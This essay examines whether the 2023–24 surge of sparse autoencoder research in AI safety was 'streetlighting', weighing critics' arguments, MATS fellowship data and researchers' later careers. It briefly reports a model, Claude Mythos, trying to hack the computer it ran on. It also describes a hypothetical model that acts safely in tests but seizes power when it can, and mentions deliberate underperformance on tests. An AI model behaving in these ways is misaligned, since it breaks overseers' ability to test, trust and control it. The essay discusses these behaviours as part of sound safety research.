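It is unclear how often this happened. Wentworth relies mostly on his own experience of talking to researchers, along with a workshop where participants had to plan complete solutions to levels of a puzzle game before playing them. He says the workshop apparently reproduced one of Carol's excuses, the added assumption, very reliably. The theory is also hard to disprove. Wentworth writes that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalization if you argue them out of the first. A researcher with good reasons for choosing an easier problem therefore has no way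 to show it. One reader, reviewing the post a year later, dismissed this part as "armchair psychologizing".

Another reviewer found the description of flinching insightful but disagreed with Wentworth about the purpose of research. The reviewer thought that people with good enough research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at "the problem". On that view, an SAE project can't be faulted just because its author mainly wanted to understand how neural networks work.

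Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He blames effective altruism student clubs for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates, and thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. A third reviewer, Thomas, replied that the post is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The program's figures for the winter of 2023–24 somewhat support this reply, since slightly more than half of the fellows were no longer students.

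### "Streetlight demos"

Stephen Casper, unlike Wentworth, wrote about SAEs by name. On 5 May 2024, before Anthropic released its paper applying SAEs to a large model, he published ten predictions about what the paper would achieve, with a probability for each. In *EIS XIII* (2024), his response to the paper, he counted three of the ten as achieved. Anthropic had found specific latents related to safety, which showed that SAEs could in principle do a useful type of task. It had not used an SAE to find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could.

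Casper concluded that the paper fell short of his expectations and gave it a score of −0.74. For each of his ten predictions, to which he had assigned a probability p, the paper earned 1 − p if it did the thing and lost p if it didn't. Its score is therefore the number of things it did minus the sum of the probabilities. Casper had expected 3.74 achievements and counted three. This shortfall is small, and his complaint depends much more on which achievements were missing.

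Casper wrote that the paper offered "streetlight demos" and cherry-picked examples. In a streetlight demo, researchers look through the dictionary for striking latents and build the demonstration around whatever they find. In the discussion below the post, he said he would have preferred researchers to begin with a fixed list of changes to a model's behaviour, such as one from another team's earlier paper, and then try to make those changes with an SAE. They would compare the results with fine-tuning, steering vectors and the many other ways of changing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE takes so much computing power before anyone can use it.

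One commenter gave an example of what a selected demonstration can hide. Anthropic had found a latent that it labelled as the concept of an advanced AI system causing unintended harm or threatening humanity. A good detector would activate strongly on text about that danger and weakly on text only slightly related to it. But among the texts that barely activated the latent, the commenter found one about destroying all technology other than "their own". An alarm based on the latent would need a threshold close to zero to catch that text. The commenter acknowledged that this example was also cherry-picked, so it raises doubt about the latent but doesn't measure how often it fails.

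Casper had also begun to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was partly "safety washing", meaning research that serves to make a company look responsible. He blamed the company's publicity for a policy memo's claim that mechanistic interpretability had been solved. Commenters thought this unfair, pointing out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had made such a claim to the British parliament and the White House, while Anthropic's researchers had openly described how much remained to be done. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought that sweeping statements about SAEs had contributed to the misunderstanding.

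Despite these criticisms, Casper wrote that SAE research was not misguided, and he had earlier listed six things it might be useful for. His standard was whether SAEs are competitive with the alternatives for diagnosing and debugging models. According to Scott Alexander in *The Story So Far*, by 2026 Anthropic was using an SAE to investigate why its model Claude Mythos sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. The investigators started from a problem rather than an attractive latent, as Casper had asked. He had also asked for a comparison with simpler tools, which a single successful investigation can't provide.

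Another commenter on *EIS XIII* defended Anthropic by arguing that only a large company could test whether SAEs work on large models, while independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments. If so, fellows and students were well placed to compare SAEs with baselines. Some of the MATS fellows did work on evaluation. But when LessWrong's editors featured Casper's post, they described mechanistic interpretability as one of the most accessible and "hottest" routes into technical AI safety, and being easy to enter does not make a field's newcomers more likely to run experiments that could show its methods in a bad light.

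### Work that also suits the companies

The LessWrong writer plex offers a different explanation for the crowd in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (October 2024). At its peak, the space race took up 4.4% of the US federal budget, which surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex argues that a partial view of what happens inside a neural network is likewise useful to the company building it, because the company's engineers might notice where the network is inefficient and then make a more capable one.

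The post's example is Hyena, a design that handles long texts with less computation than standard language models. Its developers evaluated it with benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability. According to plex, commercial incentives like this draw idealistic people into the kinds of safety research that also help build products. Training programs prepare them for well-paid, prestigious jobs, and other newcomers copy those who seem to be doing well. plex accepts that interpretability might help with AI systems only slightly more capable than people, but thinks it receives far more effort than its promise justifies.

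Wentworth describes a related filter inside AI companies. In his example, the head of a company wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two experts. One thinks racing is incompatible with safety. The other's view could be read generously to mean that racing is sometimes a good idea. The company adopts the second view, or a version even friendlier to racing.

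These arguments are about motives, and the evidence for them is mostly circumstantial. In a later review of the post, plex stood by the main claim but mentioned two other explanations that commenters had raised. Interpretability teaches skills that are useful in ordinary machine learning jobs, and AI companies find interpretability work easy to judge because it is close to what they already do. Either could attract many people to the field even if interpretability had never improved a product.

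The Hyena example also does not involve SAEs, and the strongest versions of plex's and Casper's complaints about SAEs are hard to reconcile. If SAEs are no better than simpler tools for finding out what is wrong with a model, they are unlikely to help a company much in building the next one. But companies may have expected more from SAEs than they got, so plex could be right about why they supported the work even if it did little to speed up AI.

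### Three different complaints

People who call SAE research streetlighting may mean that it addresses the wrong problem, that too many people work on it, or that its evidence is too weak. Newcomers should leave the topic if it addresses the wrong problem, but only some of them should leave if it is overcrowded. If the evidence is too weak, they might do best to stay and run harder tests.

| Critic | Target | Main complaint |
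| --- | --- | --- |
| Wentworth | Most AI safety research | Wrong problems |
| plex | Interpretability in general | Too much effort for its promise, and a risk of speeding up AI |
| MATS staff, winter 2023–24 | Mechanistic interpretability | Over-represented in the program |
| Dan Hendrycks | SAEs by name | Wrong approach |
| Casper | SAEs by name | Weak evidence of usefulness |

Hendrycks, a safety researcher and adviser to the AI company xAI, offers the most direct argument that SAEs are the wrong approach. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes him as suggesting two reasons why researchers have struggled to make SAEs work reliably. A model may spread some concepts too widely across the network for an SAE to isolate, or its operations may not rest on a neat set of human-understandable concepts at all. If he is right about the second, a larger dictionary won't help, because there is no such set of concepts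 for it to contain. He also cites a test in which SAEs lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, though a method can lose such a test because it is immature and not only because it can't work.

Wentworth's views support critics of SAEs less than the popularity of his metaphor suggests. His post never mentions SAEs. In the discussion below it, he said that he doesn't usually count interpretability as part of the mainstream alignment work he was attacking, and that its culture is much closer to what he would want from the field. He still thought that 90% of interpretability work was bad, usually because of streetlighting, but he considered the field plausibly on track to deal with the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expected.

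The complaint that too many people worked on SAEs is the easiest to accept, and some people who like SAEs do. agarriga calls the excitement of 2023 and 2024 a bubble, but considers the later move away from SAEs an overcorrection. But whether too many people worked on SAEs depends on what the extra people would have done instead. The field would have gained if they had moved to neglected and promising questions, but might not have if they had moved to another popular topic.

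Recent work suggests that weak evidence was a problem even in the tests that researchers designed to raise standards. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the usual set of tests for comparing SAEs, and concludes that researchers should stop using two of its metrics. A newcomer who worked in good faith to improve a score on one of those metrics may not have improved the SAE itself.

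### Choosing problems that can be solved

The most common reply to Wentworth is that researchers ought to care whether they can solve a problem. Thomas, the reviewer who corrected him about MATS, wrote that much of what the post describes as streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". (The organizer of LessWrong's annual review picked out Thomas's review as particularly interesting in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, adding that these were not generally the reviews he most agreed with.)

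Suppose, again with invented numbers, that solving a hard problem would be worth 100 units of safety and a newcomer has a 1% chance of solving it. Solving an easier problem would be worth 10 units, and the newcomer has a 30% chance. The expected value is 1 unit for the hard problem and 3 for the easier one, so by this argument the newcomer should pick the easier one.

A critic can accept all of this and still question the 30%. It might be the chance of solving something that makes AI systems safer, or only the chance of producing a paper. If just one in ten such papers leads to any safety benefit, the easy problem's expected value falls to 0.3, and the hard problem is the better choice. So the dispute is about how often success on the easy problem improves safety. For SAEs, the question is how often a better reconstruction score, or a latent with a convincing label, leads to better detection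 or control of dangerous behaviour.

Leo Gao, another AI researcher, replied to Wentworth that most work in any field is bad, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. Thomas made the same point in his review of the post and added that expecting alignment to be different was therefore a very high standard. Many weak papers don't show that a field is failing. Gao compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. He thought at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were useless for building general intelligence, yet AI was advancing alarmingly fast.

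Wentworth answered that the amount of bad work mattered less to him than its popularity, and that in alignment the bad work is what spreads. Gao replied that the same had long been true of AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper showing that models improve predictably with size, though both look very important in hindsight. Gao's reply is a good answer to the claim that a field can't progress while people admire the wrong work. It is less reassuring about newcomers, who mostly work on whatever is popular and would spend their first years in the field on the other 90%.

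Gordon Worley's *Look Under the Light Post* (2018) uses the streetlight story to defend searching where the light is. In his version, the man has no idea where he dropped his keys, and other people are searching too. Each person has their own lamp, which stands for what they know and enjoy, and can call out to the others on finding something. Worley thought alignment was in this situation because nobody knew where the answer was. He advised people to work on what they are suited to, as long as they believe it is relevant, and above all on relevant problems that others are neglecting.

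The benefit can be large. If 20 people search 20 different places, each with an independent 5% chance of containing the keys, the chance that somebody finds a set is about 64%. If all 20 search the same place, it remains 5%. But Worley's argument depends on the lamps being in different places, and during the boom many newcomers had much the same lamp, since they shared tools and often mentors. They asked different questions, so they weren't all searching one spot, but if the basic hope behind SAEs was mistaken, it was mistaken for all of them. Worley's reasoning supports letting people follow their strengths, but it also counts against sending so many of them to one method.

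### When a visible option helps or harms a search

Experiments on the streetlight effect suggest when a crowd like this is harmful. Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online game in which 180 people played in groups of five, for a total of 720 rounds. In each round, players chose twice among five mountains, which represented projects. Each mountain hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, in rising order of value. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem at the start.

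Revealing a diamond raised the group's earnings by 44.5 percentage points, measured as a share of the most it could have earned. Revealing a ruby, the middling gem, reduced the share of unknown mountains that players explored by 38.6 percentage points, but it lowered earnings by only about 5% because a ruby is still worth having.

Competition weakened the effect. When Hoelzemann and colleagues let only three players profit from each mountain, instead of any number, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, and exploration fell by about 20 points instead of 38.6. When only one player could profit, the effect disappeared. Academic research resembles the original game more than the fully competitive one. They cite a finding that scientists who come second to a result still receive about 79% as many citations as those who came first. A newcomer with the fortieth SAE paper may also have had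 less to lose by being late than a company entering a crowded market.

Across all the diseases in their medical research study, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that a middling early discovery delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. They followed that lead for years, and no one identified the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak candidates. Scientists searched more widely and had the right gene by 1991, although the two diseases had attracted similar numbers of papers.

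The players in the experiment knew whether a gem was a diamond, a ruby or a topaz as soon as it was revealed, but nobody knew in the autumn of 2023 how valuable SAEs would be. The method might still have turned out to be worth a great deal, so trying it was itself exploration. The experiment fits the later part of the boom better, when people had results on larger models that were good enough for papers and jobs but hadn't yet shown much of a safety payoff.

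In the model behind the experiment, a crowd around a middling project does harm only if the alternatives have a fair chance of being much better, which also favours the defenders. In the earlier made-up case of five researchers and a known project worth 5, a single researcher who tries something else gives up 2 on average. But all five would benefit from a success in the second round, so the group can expect to gain 5, and one of them should try something else. If the chance of finding a project worth 10 is cut to 5%, and the chance of finding a worthless one rises to match, that researcher gives up 3.5 on average and the group can expect to gain only 1.25, so everyone should stay with the known project.

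But the benefit grows with the size of the group, because everyone can use what the scout finds. With 50 researchers instead of five, the benefit of trying the same unlikely idea is 12.5, while the loss is still 3.5. A field with hundreds of researchers can therefore benefit from having some newcomers try quite unlikely ideas, even if SAEs are the best option anyone knows about.

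## The case that the projects trained researchers

Critics who make the streetlight argument judge an SAE project by what it found, or could have found. Some defenders think this is the wrong test for a newcomer's project. First projects in any field rarely find much, and a researcher may go on working for decades, so these defenders ask whether the project prepared people to do better work on something else.

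Suppose a newcomer spends six months on an SAE project that turns out to be useless but makes them 10% more productive for the next ten years. They gain a year's worth of work from half a year of training, so the project was worth doing. Now suppose six months on linear probes would have made them 10% more productive too, and would also have produced a detector that somebody could use. The SAE project was still better than doing nothing, but worse than the probe project. Defenders therefore need to show that fellows learned a lot, and also give some reason to think that they learned at least about as much as they would have on another topic.

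### What a first project can teach

Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS tries to develop depth, breadth and taste in its fellows. Depth is thorough knowledge of one area of AI safety and enough technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is knowledge of the rest of the field and a stock of methods from different parts of it. Taste is judgement about how to do research, including which questions to ask, how to measure progress and when to give up on an idea.

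An SAE project was good practice in the research skills that give fast feedback. Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people find out whether they did well. Feedback takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding what to try next or whether to abandon a direction, and months for coming up with good ideas. He tells beginners to practise the fast skills first and find ways around the slow ones, for instance by extending someone else's paper or taking an idea from a mentor. A fellow in 2024 could load a published SAE, suppress a latent and see the model's answer change the same afternoon. To do that, they had to learn how to record and alter a model's activations, and how to tell a real effect from a bug.

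The project could also end in a paper. The obstacle fellows named most often was their publication record, and Nanda considers public research a newcomer's best credential because it is hard to fake. Writing up the results is also useful practice, since people often notice only then that they forgot to run an experiment.

Even the later disappointment with SAEs could support this defence. Nanda thinks novices tend to become confident in their ideas before they learn to recognize bad ones, so they can benefit from pursuing something they feel sure about and discovering that they were wrong. One mentor from the winter of 2023–24 told MATS that becoming a good researcher depends partly on the hours spent doing research, including hours on projects that fail.

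Nanda's advice supports much shorter SAE projects than fellows usually did. He recommends that newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then work in sprints of a week or two. After each sprint, he advises them to switch to something else unless the work is going very well.

He doesn't want people at the throwaway stage to worry about whether a topic is new or has gone out of fashion. By September 2025, he was steering people past that stage away from small improvements to SAEs. He still thought every beginner should know how to use an SAE, along with linear probes and activation patching (replacing some of a model's activations with those from another input to see what changes). Beginners could probably learn to use an SAE by spending a few days with a published one. A ten-week program and a four-month extension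 are much harder to justify as training, unless the project was also good research.

### What fellows and mentors reported in 2024

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked fellows to rate their own skills out of 10 at the start and end of the program. Halfway through, it asked mentors to rate the fellows on the same skills. One of these was the fellow's theory of change, or account of how their research would make AI less dangerous.

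| Skill | Average change in fellows' self-ratings | Average rating by mentors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 | 7.0 |

On the scale for research taste, a 5 meant that fellows could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions on their own. A rise of 1.35 is a little under half of that gap, which would be a lot for ten weeks.

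It is hard to know how much of the improvement was real. MATS had no comparison group, and people who have just spent ten weeks on something difficult tend to feel that they improved. But some fellows' ratings fell, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know, so the ratings may understate improvement as well as overstate it.

The depth question is also a poor test of whether skills carry over to other work. MATS asked only about technical skills relevant to the fellow's own research direction, such as using TransformerLens, so a fellow could gain two points by mastering software they would never use again.

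The mentors' ratings can't show improvement because MATS collected them only once. Mentors also thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they rated (77%) could probably write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to, 23 could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and nine could found a research organization. But mentors had already selected these fellows from a much larger pool, so many of the 43 may have been able to write such a paper when they arrived.

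The job forecast looks optimistic in hindsight. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participating fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three were unemployed. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. The sample is small, though, and predicting that someone could get an offer is a weaker claim than predicting that they will take a job.

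None of these figures separates SAE fellows from the rest of the cohort.

### What alumni said later

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports a survey of people from the program's first four cohorts. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, either independently or in a job or internship, and 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. People whose careers are going well may be more likely to answer the survey. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were.

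All four cohorts finished their main phase before the boom, so few of the respondents can have done SAE projects at MATS. The survey is more useful as evidence about which parts of the program helped. Among respondents, 82% said peers were a significant source of value or the most valuable part of MATS, and 72% said the same of mentors. Fellows working on other topics, such as evaluations, also have peers and mentors. If most of the learning came from other people, fellows with SAE projects may well have learned a great deal for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

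MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and this time many of them had been fellows during the boom. It received 123 responses and analysed 106. MATS gives no response rate, but the two 2024 cohorts had about 150 fellows, and 33 respondents had last taken part in one of those cohorts or its extension, which suggests that about a fifth responded. The real rate is probably a little higher, because fellows who returned later count under the later cohort. Of the 33, 27 had published something since MATS and 17 had a paper at a top conference. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

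The survey also asked how MATS had helped. Thirty-two respondents, fewer than a third, named research or technical skill, the benefit that this defence of SAE projects depends on. Thirty named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that people named skills less often than connections and credentials. That is true if the last three answers are grouped, since they total 75 mentions, but skill was the most common single answer.

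### Five people who wrote SAE papers

Defenders' best example is probably Hoagy Cunningham, first author on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. By May 2024 he was at Anthropic, where he worked with Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Casper faulted for its "streetlight demos".

He later turned to linear probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, using little computation. Their probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and added almost no computation. Nanda praised Cunningham's work on probes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and called himself "a big convert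 to probes". Cunningham then led the probe methods and their evaluation for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes defences against jailbreaks that are efficient enough for everyday use. A researcher who entered the field through SAEs therefore helped produce a safety benefit.

Joseph Bloom worked under Nanda in the winter 2023–24 cohort and wrote SAELens, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page. He co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, and at LASR, another research program, he mentored a paper on a flaw in SAEs. He now runs the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. His team studies how to audit and monitor models, including how to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. It examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release.

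Adam Karvonen joined MATS's summer 2024 cohort and worked on evaluating SAEs, according to the program's *Adam Karvonen* page. According to his 2025 résumé, he led the infrastructure for SAEBench, a project with more than ten collaborators, and helped maintain a popular library for training SAEs. He won a one-year research grant and returned to MATS to work with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues have since trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. In the tenth MATS cohort, Karvonen mentored a project on the same method with Nanda.

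Subhash Kantamneni, a co-author of that work, had earlier led a study with Joshua Engels and other colleagues. They tested whether SAEs improve on existing baselines for probing when labelled examples are scarce, unbalanced, partly wrong or unlike the data the probe is later used on. Engels was a MATS fellow and a doctoral student at MIT, where he wrote the thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). According to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)* page, he is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he studies the later stages of model training and tests how robust alignment methods are. His colleague Conmy lists him as a co-author of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

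These five are easy to find because they did well. Someone who wrote one SAE paper in 2024 and returned to a software job is much less likely to have a web page about it. At least three of the five also had relevant experience before their SAE work at MATS. Bloom had studied the internals of decision transformers, a type of model that chooses actions. Karvonen had been a research engineer for more than a year and a half and had written a paper on a chess-playing language model. Engels was already in a research group. They might have done equally well after starting on something else. The cases still show that a person could begin with SAEs and then move to other methods.

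### Would another topic have taught as much?

A probing project would have taught most of the same skills. Someone who trains a linear probe also has to record activations and debug experiments, and gets results within hours. In addition, they have to build a labelled dataset and check whether the probe works on cases unlike its training data. One practice project Nanda suggested in 2025 was to take published probes for whether a statement is true, rebuild them on a newer model, and try to break them.

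Evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) also give quick feedback, since people can often see within minutes whether an attack worked. They usually involve less work with a model's internals but more practice at defining precisely the behaviour people are worried about. SAEs were probably better training than either for a fellow who wanted to become an interpretability researcher, but this is much less clear for one who just wanted to work on AI safety.

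Building SAE tools was good engineering practice. Training SAEs well requires handling very large numbers of activations, and maintaining a library requires writing code that strangers can use. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. Bloom and Karvonen got a lot of this practice, but a fellow who downloaded an SAE and ran a case study on a small model got much less. In the 2024 alumni survey, one former machine learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

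Any alternative project would also have needed a mentor, and a badly supervised evaluation project could easily have taught less than a well-supervised SAE project. This is a good reason for a newcomer to follow a good mentor, but not for the mentor to choose SAEs. Nanda could have supervised more projects on probes in 2024, and he has since co-authored several papers on them.

The strongest reason to doubt the training defence is that an easy metric may give fellows misleading feedback about their research taste. Suppose a fellow changes an SAE's design, the reconstruction error falls, and a conference accepts the paper. Both results suggest the idea was good, even though neither depended on the SAE getting better at a downstream task. After a year of this, the fellow may have become very good at lowering reconstruction error but no better at choosing problems. Self-ratings wouldn't reveal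 this, because someone with misplaced confidence would rate their own taste highly.

Mentors are supposed to correct for it. Nanda suggests that newcomers write down what they expect their mentor to say before each meeting and ask about anything that surprised them. This is probably a fast way to acquire a mentor's taste. But during the boom many mentors were enthusiastic about SAEs, so a fellow who imitated them well would have picked up the enthusiasm too. Imitation also makes later changes of direction hard to interpret, because a fellow who dropped SAEs in 2025 might have weighed the evidence carefully or followed their mentor again.

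Not every SAE project had an easy metric. Kantamneni and Engels compared SAEs with baselines on a task that people cared about for other reasons, which is the habit critics wanted newcomers to learn. How an SAE project affected someone's research taste probably depended a lot on which question they asked.

A crowded topic may also have made a first paper less valuable to its author. Cunningham's 2023 paper has 1,062 citations by MATS's count, but it came out before the topic was crowded. A year later, an applicant with an SAE paper was competing with many others who had one, and might have stood out more with a paper on a neglected topic. Crowding also has some benefits for authors, since more people can judge their work, cite it and use their code. BatchTopK became a standard design partly because so many people were training SAEs. Authors who came late with a minor variation that few people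 needed probably gained least, though nobody seems to have checked how employers regarded such papers.

### The comparison nobody has made

No study compares fellows who worked on SAEs with fellows who worked on other topics. The cleanest comparison would use mentors who could supervise either an SAE or a probing project, and assign the topic by coin toss to fellows willing to do either. The two groups would have the same mentors, peers, stipend and schedule. A year after the program, every fellow would spend a week on the same unfamiliar research problem, unrelated to SAEs or probes, and graders who didn't know the fellows' histories would score the results. This would test whether skills carry over, which the MATS question about depth did not.

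Detecting a difference between topics would take many fellows. Suppose graders sorted results into good and bad, and one topic raised the share of good ones from 60% to 75%. A study would need about 150 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That total of 300 is about twice the size of the two 2024 cohorts combined. Graded scores carry more information than pass or fail. If one topic raised the average score by half a standard deviation, about 63 fellows in each group would be enough.

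A cheaper, retrospective study could match each SAE fellow with someone in the same cohort and with the same mentor who worked on a different topic and had a similar record on arrival. That record is hard to measure. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS could afford coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, and 40% of the fellows it accepted had perfect scores, so the test couldn't distinguish between the best of them.

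Most of the trainees in Nanda's training phase that winter didn't get a place in Berkeley. Comparing them with those who did would mix the effect of attending MATS with the ability that got people selected, and it would show nothing about the choice of topic. MATS now has much better records. It scored applicants for its summer 2026 cohort on research, technical and soft skills before mentors ranked them, but the boom was over by then.

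## The case that sparse autoencoders were a sound research bet

Someone who defends the projects as training can accept that the research produced nothing useful. Other defenders think the research was worth doing, some because SAEs were a good bet on the evidence available in 2023, whatever happened later, and others because SAEs work well for the right tasks.

### What researchers could expect in 2023

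Chris Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team at Anthropic was focusing on superposition to lay a foundation for larger goals. Attempts to interpret neurons directly were going badly. Nick Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used a language model to explain another model's neurons, and about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues had the neurons in their small model rated for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

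SAEs offered a way around this that took few resources and needed no labels, and the results impressed even some doubters. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion on the value of the field, one participant thought existing work was very far from being useful because it explained so little of models' performance, but still considered the dictionary learning results good news overall.

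It made sense for people to try SAEs, but how many should have tried them is a separate question. Suppose the method had a 20% chance of being workable, and that if it was, each team had an independent 10% chance of getting it to work. Twenty teams would have a 17.6% chance of success and forty would have 19.7%, so the second twenty would add only about 2 percentage points. If those twenty instead worked on a neglected method with just a 5% chance of being workable, and the same 10% chance per team, they would have a 4.4% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they show how SAEs could have been the best bet available and still have attracted too many people.

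In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the reason for making the bet was mistaken because he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car detector in the image network Inception v1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

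He blames the unreadable neurons in Inception v1's last layer mostly on flaws in the network's architecture. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture while keeping the network's size and training data the same, he finds that 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons are easy to interpret. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, about 90% of the neuron activity he examined had one main job, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

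If Cammarata is right, SAEs were a solution to a problem that hardly existed. That doesn't make the bet foolish in 2023, when he believed in superposition himself and lacked the models and tools he has now. It does suggest that the field divided its researchers badly. Dozens of newcomers worked on SAEs, and a few of them could have looked for a second example of superposition like the car and the dogs.

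### Finding concepts that nobody has named

By early 2025, SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods in several comparisons, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had decided to do less work on them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, point out that in all these comparisons researchers had specified the concept in advance, for example to detect basketball players or make a model more sycophantic. SAEs did well when researchers used them to find concepts they had not specified, such as what makes people click on a headline.

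They expect SAEs to struggle when the concept is already known. A reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation, so a classifier that sees only the latents has less information to use. If researchers want a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, asking it to is hard to beat, because companies train models to follow instructions. But an SAE can supply a long list of candidate concepts, and researchers can pick the ones that fit their question.

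Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines. They selected the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model describe what the headlines that activated each latent had in common. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. In at least this test of discovery, SAEs beat reasonable baselines. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

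A mediocre SAE can also be good enough for discovering hypotheses. If a latent labelled "surprise" misses a third of surprising headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who only wants a hypothesis can label the headlines by another method and test whether surprise predicts clicks, without using the SAE again.

Peng and colleagues take another example from Anthropic, whose researchers studied how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before Claude began the second line. This suggested that Claude plans its rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. They used a close relative of SAEs, which the position paper counts as the same family. The most relevant example for safety may be a study that used an SAE to examine the human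 preference data companies use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

The position paper uses "unknown" in a modest sense: a concept is unknown if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise. Hopes for SAEs were much larger in 2023. In an online exchange with Anthropic researcher Sam Marks, Nanda recalled that people had wanted SAEs to find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break a model down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding unexpected concepts, but considered this a weaker claim on its own.

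Simple methods can also make discoveries. Marks mentioned that linear probes had also identified misleading correlations in a dataset, a task at which SAEs had at first seemed unusually good. Another participant in the discussion doubted that SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, which don't require access to the model's internals or a trained dictionary.

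Much of the benefit may also lie outside AI safety. The position paper suggests using SAEs to study how speeches in Congress describe immigration, which symptoms in medical records predict how patients fare, and what judges consider when they set bail. These uses give social scientists good reason to learn the method, but they do less to justify a safety fellow spending 2024 on lowering reconstruction error. Better dictionaries might make discovery easier too, though.

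### Problems that more data can't easily fix

Marks defends a different use, for cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that separate it from everything else. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and he thinks most of the rest comes from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition".

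Marks argues in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing behaviour that people can see. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developers can collect flattering answers, penalise them and train again. Marks doesn't expect interpretability to beat this, so he considers most work on steering vectors and accurate classifiers a poor application of interpretability.

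Developers sometimes can't get the data they need to find or fix a model's flaw. If every chest X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy X-ray from another, a classifier trained on them may learn to recognize the hospital rather than the disease. Fixing the data could mean moving sick patients. A more worrying case is a model that behaves well only until it sees a real chance to seize power. Developers can stage such chances, but if the model can tell that they are staged, it will behave exactly like a safe model in every test and differ only in what it computes.

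Marks and his colleagues tried this idea on short professional biographies with a method called SHIFT. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier trained on it learned to identify gender. SHIFT breaks the classifier's decision into latents, a person interprets them, and the researchers switch off the irrelevant ones.

A toy version shows why this can work. The classifier adds 3 points if a "woman" latent is active and 1 point if a "medicine" latent is active, and it labels anyone with more than 2 points a nurse. In the training data, nurses get 4 points and professors get 0, so it labels everyone correctly. But a male nurse gets 1 point and a female professor gets 3, so it mislabels both. With the "woman" latent switched off, all nurses get 1 point and all professors get 0. The researchers can then use the original data to reset the threshold to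 one half, without needing any biographies of male nurses.

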